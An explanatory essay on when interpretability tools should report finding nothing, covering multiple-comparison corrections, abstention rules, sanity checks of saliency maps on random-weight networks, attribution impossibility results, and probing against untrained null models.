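# When an interpretability tool should report that it found nothing

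## What it means for an interpretability tool to find nothing

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Much of this research looks for the part of a network that produces a given behaviour, such as a chatbot refusing a dangerous request. A localization is the claim that a behaviour or a piece of information depends on one particular part, called the site. Tools for finding sites usually return a ranked list of parts, a heat map or a wiring diagram. Few of them can report that no such part exists.

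Finding nothing has practical uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes checking that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most require looking inside the model, because behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A tool that always names a site cannot help with this check. It can also do damage through false-positive localization, where it names a site when none exists or when the named site is nothing special, and people then edit or monitor the wrong part of the model.

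### What the tools look at, and what they return

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. The network computes these numbers, called activations, using weights, which are numbers fixed in advance by training. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Every head and perceptron adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one head's output, run the rest of the computation, and see what changes.

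Attribution methods score every input or component by how much it contributed to an output. For an image classifier, the scores form a heat map that covers every pixel, whatever the image shows.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations at one place in a model. The result is an accuracy score. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), an essay on causal claims in interpretability, explains that an accurate probe for refusal shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but does not show whether the layer computes it.

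Activation patching tests directly whether a component affects a network's output. The researcher runs the network on one input and replaces the component's activation with the one from a different run, with zero, or with an average. The component's score is M before the replacement minus M after it, where M is some measure of the output, such as how much more likely the model is to give the right answer than a wrong one. A large score shows the effect of this replacement on these prompts, but it doesn't establish that the component is *the* mechanism.

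Circuit discovery combines many such measurements to find a circuit, a subgraph of components and connections that is supposed to carry out the task. Researchers check its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. Some algorithms, as Barez and colleagues describe, keep the highest-scoring connections. If the number kept is fixed, the graph is never empty. Another algorithm, ACDC, prunes each connection whose effect falls below a threshold that the user sets, so it could in principle leave an empty graph.

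### Why a ranking always returns something

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examines an earlier method for making a model's answers more truthful. The model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The method trains one probe per head to separate truthful from untruthful answers, then keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

A top-16 rule would return 16 heads for each of two hypothetical networks. In the first, 16 heads carry 80% of the effect, about 5% each. In the second, every head carries roughly 0.1%, so any 16 heads together carry about 1.6%. Computation in the second network is distributed, meaning that many parts each contribute a little, and the rule's choice of heads there depends mostly on measurement error.

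Now suppose that no head carries any information and the scores are pure noise. If they are independent draws from a bell curve, the largest of 1,024 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the sixteenth largest is about 2.2 above. For example, a probe of such a head, tested on 400 examples split evenly between true and false, scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The best of 1,024 such probes will score about 58%. An ordinary significance test of that probe alone would give a probability of less than one in a thousand of scoring that well by luck.

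The scores contain most of the information needed to tell these networks apart, but a top-16 rule keeps their order and discards their sizes. We also need a rough idea of how large a top score must be before chance stops being a good explanation for it. Brain imaging researchers faced this problem some years before interpretability researchers did.

### The dead salmon

Functional MRI tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and researchers look for voxels whose signal changes when the subject performs a task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported such an experiment on one dead salmon in a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. According to their later journal version, the experimenters showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations (the poster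 gives 15) and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They showed the photographs in 12 blocks of four, with 12 seconds of rest after each block. The scanner recorded 140 images of the whole volume.

The analysis then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. It flagged a voxel when a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, and kept only groups of at least three flagged voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed. They included a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller region in the spinal column.

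This is the problem of multiple comparisons. A threshold of one in 1,000 is strict for a single test, but 8,064 tests at that threshold produce about eight false alarms. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would exceed 99.9%. The voxels were not independent, because neighbouring ones share signal and the standard processing smooths the image further. False alarms therefore tend to come in clumps, so requiring a minimum cluster size gives weak protection.

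Statisticians have two common ways to correct for this. The first limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive across all the tests. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so a 5% limit across 8,064 voxels becomes about six in a million for each voxel. The second limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Bennett and colleagues applied a family-wise correction suited to smoothed images and, separately, a false-discovery correction. No voxel passed either one, even when they relaxed the limits from 5% to 25%.

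Correction reduces power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there. For the 1,024 probes, a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level raises the accuracy needed for a significant result from about 54%, the threshold for a single probe, to nearly 60%. This rules out the probe that reached 58% by luck. But a probe that can read the truth from a head with a real accuracy of 57% would pass the lower threshold almost nine times in ten, and the higher one only about one time in eight. Bennett and colleagues suspected that some researchers skipped correction because they were reluctant to lose power. In 2008, 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* had corrected, but at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had. Some bloggers read Bennett and colleagues' own poster as evidence that the fish was still thinking, but Live Science's *Dead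 Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* quotes Craig Bennett, who led the study, as saying that its aim was to persuade the minority of researchers who didn't correct.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) borrows the term "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis pipeline returns an explanation even though it was run on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Such a system, whether a network or a dataset, is called a null model. The essay's first example, a scan of an untrained language model for traces of positive and negative sentiment, is an easy case because a multiple-comparison correction removes the false findings. Effects that are far above chance but also appear in an untrained network are harder to handle. A Bonferroni correction doesn't remove them, because they are real properties of the activations and only the explanation is wrong.

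Comparisons can also be counted across a whole research programme. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about the internals of models trained on biological data. About 40 were at least directionally positive, roughly 27 of those survived their main null comparison, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest one. If the work had been published as 40 separate positive findings, readers could not have known how many hypotheses were tested or how few survived.

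### "Is there anything?" and "where is it?"

The salmon analysis produced a location before anyone had established that there was something to locate. Finding out whether something is there takes a different test from finding out where it is. To test whether anything is there, a researcher can compare the best score, or the total effect of all candidates together, with what the same search yields on a null model. To test the location, the researcher can compare the parts that the tool identified with a matched random control, a set of randomly chosen parts of the same number and kind. Barez and colleagues recommend this second comparison whenever someone claims that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. If removing the 16 heads that a tool identified does no more harm than removing 16 others from the same layers, the localization has failed, though the behaviour may still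 be real.

A ranking answers only the second question and assumes the answer to the first is yes. People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that the network does not contain the information because a search for a site found nothing. An empty or inconclusive search can have at least five different causes.

| Situation | Is there anything? | Where is it? | The right report |
|---|---|---|---|
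| The information is absent | No | Nowhere | "Not found at these places in these forms; the search would have caught an effect of size X" |
| Many parts each contribute a little | Yes | No small site | "Present but not localized; the top 16 parts carry 1.6%" |
| Several copies each suffice | Yes | In each copy | "A suffices and so does B; neither is necessary" |
| The instrument lacks power | Unknown | Unknown | "Inconclusive; effects smaller than X would have gone unseen" |
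| Several explanations fit equally well | Yes | The evidence does not decide | "These explanations all fit; this experiment would separate them" |

Absence is the hardest of these to establish, because any search covers a finite set of places and encodings. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves. Under that standard, a negative result supports only the words "not established", because the influence may run through a different subspace of the activations, a nonlinear code, or components outside the tested set. This is a sensible default, but it seems too strict as a permanent rule, because an auditor could never lean towards absence, however thorough the search. The report in the table is stronger because it states which effects the search has excluded.

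Distributed computation and redundancy are easy to confuse because in both cases removing any single part may change almost nothing. Under redundancy, which philosophers call overdetermination, several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so another takes over when one is removed (the hydra effect). Running the network with only one part intact separates the two cases, because a redundant pathway will produce the behaviour by itself, while one head out of a thousand small contributors will not. Intermediate cases are common. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

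An interpretability tool may find nothing because the effect is absent or because the tool is too weak to detect it. The usual safeguard is a positive control, which tests the tool on a case where the effect is known to be present, but passing that test may not be enough. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), an example from outside AI, looked for an effect in physiological recordings and found none, although its positive controls passed for individual participants. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person gave the individual-level analysis too little power to detect any plausible effect. The known effect used as a control was presumably large, while the one being sought would have been small. A positive control for an interpretability tool should therefore be about as faint as the thing the auditor fears missing.

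An explanation is identifiable when the evidence singles it out, which depends on the experiments someone has run as well as on the network. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't tell them apart, but a magnet will. When an explanation isn't identifiable, two runs of a tool can return different circuits, which a researcher may take as a sign that there is no circuit. One common cause is redundancy, where the network has two copies of a mechanism and a circuit containing just one copy, whichever it is, can reproduce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers in this position to report the whole class of explanations that fit, instead of only the one the algorithm found. It adds that more precise error bars do not by themselves resolve the ambiguity, though a different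 kind of intervention may.

### Error rates, confidence and the cost of silence

A tool that can report "nothing" can still accept a case with nothing in it or miss something that is present. Its false-positive rate is how often it accepts empty cases, and its power is how often it accepts cases where the thing is present. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures both for software that proposes simplified descriptions of physical systems. A standard test checks whether such a description predicts its own future. The description "every state is zero" can pass because zero stays zero, and it did so on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. On constructed systems with known answers, this test alone accepted 47 of 72 empty candidates, a false-positive rate of 65%. Adding a second test, which requires the description to preserve measurable quantities chosen beforehand, reduced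 this to 0 of 72. Together, the tests accepted all 24 correct descriptions when the experimenters supplied them, but only 17 of 24 when the software had to estimate them from data. The ratio of power to the false-positive rate determines how much a positive report should change an auditor's opinion.

A labelling test can reject every null feature and still accept labels that a second test doesn't support. The same study examined features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into thousands of candidate concepts, had extracted from language models. The usual labelling test, which checks whether a feature is unusually active around a given concept, rejected all 16 null features. But when the experimenters removed the accepted features one at a time, the effect on the model's predictions supported the label for only 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The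 difference from the controls shows that the labels carried real information.

Many tools attach a confidence to each answer. A tool is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a tool names 50 sites at 90% confidence in networks where the truth is known. If 45 are correct, the tool is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are correct, it is overconfident, since its answers at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time. A calibrated tool can still be useless. For example, if exactly one of 1,024 heads is the right one, a program that picks a head at random and reports 0.1% confidence is calibrated.

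Confidence is more useful when the tool can abstain, meaning that it gives no answer and reports that it gave none. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines two measures of performance for predictors that can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases the tool answers, and selective risk is its average error on those cases. Suppose a tool is run on 200 networks, answers for 120 of them and is wrong on 12. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 10%. If it would have been wrong on 40 of the remaining 80, forcing it to answer every case would raise its error rate to 26%. Either measure can be misleading alone, because a tool can reach full coverage by guessing and very low selective risk by answering only the most obvious case.

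Whether a tool should answer or report nothing depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes three formulations: assign a loss to abstaining and minimize the expected loss, fix a tolerable error rate and answer as often as it allows, or fix the coverage (the share of cases answered) and make as few errors as possible. The first goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), written for pattern-recognition systems. Let a correct answer have a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of *c*. If the most probable answer has probability *p*, answering has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so Chow's rule is to abstain whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where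 one should answer only above a probability of 0.8, and the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. For an auditor who loses ten days to a wrong site and one day to a missing answer, *c* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

The rule also shows when a tool should never abstain. With two possible answers, the better guess is right at least half the time, so the tool should always answer if abstaining is at least half as bad as an error. With 1,024 equally likely heads, the best guess is right about 0.1% of the time, so the tool should always answer only if abstaining is practically as bad as an error, which is true for hardly any auditor.

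All of this relies on the probabilities being right. If a tool attaches 90% to answers that are correct 70% of the time, then at *c* = 0.2 it will answer under the rule, with a true expected loss of 0.3 instead of the 0.2 for reporting nothing. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer as a partial remedy.

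In localization, "there is no site" is also an answer. It can be false, and it needs a probability like any other. A tool that abstains doesn't give this answer either. A tool searching 1,024 heads for a single site therefore needs 1,025 possible answers, plus the option to abstain. If "no site" is missing and the probabilities have to sum to one, the probability that belonged to it goes to the heads, and a head can then pass a confidence threshold in a network that has no site.

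## Saliency maps on networks with randomised weights

An attribution method cannot report "no site", but its output could still look different when there is nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for image classifiers. It compared heat maps, known as saliency maps, for trained networks with those for the same networks with random weights, and found that some of the maps barely changed.

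### How the maps are computed

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. An image classifier gives each class a score, and the gradient measures, for every pixel, how fast that score would change if the pixel got slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes this for all pixels at once by working backwards from the score through the layers. Many of the units in these layers are ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. On the way back, the signal passes only through ReLUs whose input was positive.

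Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient calculation by also setting negative signals to zero at each ReLU. The resulting maps have crisp outlines and look better than plain gradients, but they are no longer gradients of the score.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, often an all-black image, and moves in small steps to the real image. It averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies the average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the image and the baseline. Suppose a model outputs 3x₁ − 2x₂, the input is (1, 4) and the baseline is (0, 0). The gradient is (3, −2) for every input. Integrated gradients gives scores of (3, −8), which add up to the model's output of −5. If x₂ were 0, its score would be 0 whatever its weight. Gradient × input, a related method that needs less computation, multiplies the image by a single gradient and gives the same result here.

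### What changed when the weights were random

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a network cumulatively, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the first, and drew a new map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomised single layers, leaving the rest intact. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels of two sets of small images, handwritten digits and items of clothing, and trained networks that memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images.

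Their main measure of similarity was Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it on the signed scores and again on absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class. For the photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. As a check, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four measures were near zero.

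| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| GradCAM (a coarse map based on the last convolutional layer) | Changed | Changed, more fragmented |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost unchanged | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Outline of the object remained, signs scrambled | Outline remained, signs changed |

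Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map even when every layer's weights were random. In one example, it gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network that estimates children's ages from skeletal X-rays and for a copy of that network with completely random weights.

The maps look plausible on a random network because they trace edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues work this out for a one-layer network that slides a 3 × 3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up whatever the filter's weights are. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures that closely resemble some saliency maps.

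For integrated gradients, the outline has another source, which is the multiplication by the input. A black background has the value zero, so it is also zero in the map, and the object stands out however random the gradient is. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this multiplication carries the input's pattern into the map regardless of the weights. They also found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text. Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on the measure. The rank correlation stays high as the layers are reset when it is calculated on absolute values, but with signed scores it falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random.

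Passing this test shows only that a method's map depends on the network's weights. A method can pass without ever reporting that it found nothing. The gradient method passed because its map changed when the weights were randomised, but it still returned a map for the random network. An auditor who has only that map can't see the change without a second network to compare it with.

### The dispute over the test

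*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task biased the result against guided backpropagation. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. If the maps for a random network and a trained network both highlight the digit, both may be right, and we learn little about the method from their similarity.

They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should attend to a part of the image that a random network would not single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group of classes. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for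 the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The evidence is a set of example maps, though, and it doesn't help a user whose images show one centred object, as ImageNet images usually do. On such images the map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also point out that if both methods pass the test on the new tasks, the test may be too weak to distinguish them.

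A second objection concerns the similarity measure and the order in which the layers are reset. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that SSIM favours noisy maps in this test. One factor in its formula contains the covariance between two patches, so two unrelated noise maps score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods gain an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

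Resetting the top layers also leaves part of the computation intact. If the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on the grass in a photograph, the network's output can't either, so a correct map will leave the grass dark before and after the reset. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of activations differ in strength by a factor of ten and feed into a unit with random weights. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution will exceed it only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. Binder and colleagues reset one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, and found that its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original ones. The network had changed only in part, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

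Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by blurring parts of 1,000 ImageNet images. In each image, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest scores on each method's map and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which roughly reverses the earlier ranking. They acknowledge that this test has problems too, because blurring produces images unlike those the network was trained on. Their argument about the top layers is also weaker once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps had hardly changed even then.

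Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, to remove the advantage of noise. On ResNet-18 this reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods only from about 0.50 to 0.46, so noise of the kind that averaging removes accounts for a small part of the gap. The other version drops similarity altogether. It computes the entropy of a map's scores, a measure of how spread out their values are, and reports the relative increase when all the layers are randomised:

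(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A faithful map should become more disordered as the network does. Under this version of the test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods. All ten methods changed at least somewhat, so all passed on a yes-or-no basis, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, a map of random numbers, included as a floor, outranked GradCAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74.

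All these critics accept the original principle that a map cannot explain what a network has learned if it stays the same whatever the network has learned. They reject using similarity scores to rank methods whose maps do change. Failing the test is therefore evidence against a method on the network and images tested, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour, even on that network and those images.

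Researchers still use the test regularly. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies it from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) keeps the original top-down order and absolute rank correlations, both of which the critics had faulted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a wider choice of null models, including networks with one reinitialised block and partly trained checkpoints, because each is suited to a different question.

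### When a score of zero does not mean no effect

A saliency map can depend on every weight and still fail to answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider how a model's output would change if one feature changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital might ask whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark.

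Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP scores a feature by averaging what it adds to the output when it joins each possible subset of the other features.

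The theorem also assumes that some baseline inputs lie outside the small range in question, and that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

An example with one feature shows why the methods fail. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model is flat around 1 and another rises steeply there, but both output 0 at both points. Both get a score of zero because the score depends only on the outputs at those points, although only the first model is insensitive to the feature near 1.

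"No better than guessing" has an exact meaning here. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all the models that respond to the feature, that a user's rule detects the response. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all the models that don't respond, that the rule correctly reports no response. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for any rule that uses only the attributions. A rule that detects the response at least 90% of the time in every responsive model will therefore raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some unresponsive one. A biased coin does equally well.

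This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ten networks for each of eight standard datasets, moving features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, including the gradient, which had passed the randomisation test.

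The result matters when a tool reports that it found nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values (the scores that SHAP computes) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem does not support that inference without further assumptions about the model.

Two methods avoid this problem. If the change in the feature is small enough, the gradient perfectly separates models that respond to it from models that don't. For larger changes, a user can vary the feature many times and check directly whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, the user can also calculate how many trials are needed to detect an effect of a given size. For ten pixels and a change in output of more than 1%, about 20,000 evaluations detect over 90% of real effects with no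 false alarms. A negative result from this procedure therefore has a known statistical power, unlike a SHAP score of zero.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. The proof, which has been checked by computer, relies on there being several equally good models that rank the features differently. The theorem does not rule out a ranking that leaves strongly correlated features unordered, which would be a limited form of abstention.

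### Detecting doubtful attributions

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) presents a method for estimating which of an amortised explainer's attributions are poor. Exact SHAP scores require one evaluation of the model for every subset of features, which is 4,096 evaluations for 12 features and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 58. An amortised explainer is a second model trained to predict the scores in one step, but some of its predictions are wrong. For a lukewarm review of a pizza that a classifier had labelled negative, the amortised explainer missed the words "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than".

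The method estimates the error on a given input in one of two ways. The first trains the explainer 20 times with different random seeds and measures how much the scores vary. The second trains another network to predict the squared difference between the amortised scores and those from a slower sampling method. The user then chooses a coverage, say 50%, and the half of the inputs with the lowest estimated error keep their amortised attributions.

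| Task | Average squared error, all inputs | Average squared error, accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income (UCI-Adult) | 0.014 | under 0.003 |
| Predicting how often people share an article (UCI-News) | 0.032 | under 0.025 |
| Classifying reviews (Yelp) | 0.11 | under 0.07 |
| Detecting toxic text (Toxigen) | 0.032 | under 0.007 |

On the two text tasks, the second estimate picked out the poor attributions almost as well as an oracle that knew the true errors.

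The method still returns scores for doubtful inputs. It runs the slower sampling procedure on them and takes a weighted average of the two sets of scores, with weights fitted separately for different levels of uncertainty. This average was usually closer to the high-compute scores than either set alone. After 20% of the Yelp attributions were recomputed, the worst 4% agreed with the high-compute ranking better than the worst 10% had before. A user could instead withhold the doubtful cases, and the table shows how much that would improve the results.

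The method has two limits for an auditor. It measures error as the distance from SHAP scores, so even an attribution with zero error has every weakness of those scores covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The user also fixes the coverage, so if the user calibrates the method on a random network, it will accept about half of that network's attributions too. SHAP scores are well defined for random weights, and an explainer may learn to predict them accurately.

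Little work exists on attribution methods that withhold an answer. Much of the nearby research is about classifiers that abstain. For example, *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) explains why a linear classifier abstained. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) is more relevant because it presents REX, a system that learns to reject low-quality attributions from any explainer. REX learns from users' feedback, which could be a weakness here, since people may well approve of a crisp map from an untrained network.

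*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) rejects an attribution when the model's epistemic uncertainty is high, meaning that the model was trained on too little relevant data, and reports that lack of training as the explanation. This is close to the right answer for a random network, provided that the uncertainty estimate is high for such a network. The method would not catch a misleading attribution for a confident prediction. Running both methods on networks with random weights and counting how many attributions they withhold would test them directly.

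## Probes and sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

To compare saliency maps from a trained and a random network, a researcher needs a measure of similarity, and critics of the randomisation test disputed that measure. Probes are easier to compare because each produces a single score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test and applies it to three probes.

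### A p-value from random networks

The researcher trains a probe on one layer of the trained network and records its score. The next step is to create B networks with the same architecture but random weights, train a new probe on each in the same way, and record those scores too. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The formula comes from ranking the trained network among the B random ones by score. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places, so its probability of finishing in the top k would be k / (B + 1). A network in place k has k − 1 others at or above it, so its p-value under the formula is also k / (B + 1). When training makes no difference, p is therefore 5% or lower at most 5% of the time. If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat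 the trained one, for example, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The added 1 keeps p from being zero when the trained network beats all B random networks, which happens by luck once in B + 1 tries. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100. With 20, a result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all of them. With 100, it is still significant if up to four match or beat the trained network.

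This floor is a problem when a researcher tests many places at once. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers lowers the threshold to 1/240, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. A correction for 1,024 attention heads takes at least 20,479 random networks. The researcher can instead record only the best score in each network, trained or random, and rank those scores. Twenty random networks are then enough again, however many places the search covers.

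With this test, a probing study can report that it found nothing. The essay claims that no "dead salmons", or false positives, can remain if the random networks have entirely new weights. That claim is slightly too strong, because up to one random network in 20 would still pass at the 5% level.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Two of the experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, and compared it with 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For sentiment, the experimenters took 1,000 sentences from film reviews, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. The gap between the trained model and the copies widened in the later layers,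 so the test may have lacked the power to detect a real difference there.

A sentiment probe can work on a random network because the network assigns each word, such as "terrible", the same random list of numbers every time. Random layers mix these numbers without erasing them, so the probe can learn that sentences containing the resulting pattern tend to be negative. The probe learns about sentiment from its training data, and the network only has to keep different words distinguishable.

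The second experiment trained probes on 500 sentences to predict each word's part of speech. Only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always picks the most common tag.

For the third, the experimenters repeated part of a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on whether language models represent where places are. The probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small research model, on the place's name. Its score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average location. This time, the 100 comparison networks kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer) and had random weights everywhere else.

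The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. The score fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through all the random layers. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. With 100 random networks, the p-value would be 0.0099 whether the gap was 3 standard deviations or 25, so a report should give the effect size along with the p-value.

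The essay concludes that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what is in the embeddings. To support this, the final layers need to score higher than both the embeddings and the random layers, which lose some of the information. Beating a score of 0.38 isn't enough, because a layer that only preserved the embeddings' 0.45 would also beat it.

### When a layer fails the test

A layer that fails the comparison with an untrained network may still contain the property. The essay makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the token embeddings and can still read after random layers. Failing means that the experiment did not show the probe reading the property better from this layer than from an untrained network. The right report is then "present, but training has not measurably added to it", not "absent". An auditor should use the probe's accuracy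 to judge whether a monitor could read the property from this layer, and the comparison with untrained networks to judge what the model has learned.

What a pass means depends on which of the essay's null models the researcher uses.

| Null model | What a higher score for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributed something |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The trained layers add information or lose less of it |
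| One block of layers reinitialised | That block matters |
| Activations rotated at random | The finding depends on particular neurons or directions |
| A partly trained checkpoint | Later training contributed something |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the labels are related |

Some of these nulls do not suit every tool. A linear probe usually scores the same on rotated activations because its weights can rotate to match, so rotation is a better null for claims about individual neurons. Shuffled labels are the weakest null in the table for a claim about learning, since a random network's activations can also be related to the labels. Compute is rarely an obstacle, because rotating activations, reinitialising one block or shuffling labels requires no retraining and at most one extra pass of the data through the network.

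### Random labels instead of random weights

An earlier method randomises the task instead of the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. They drew the tags at roughly the frequencies of the real ones. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

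They applied this to ELMo, another language model from 2018, and to an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

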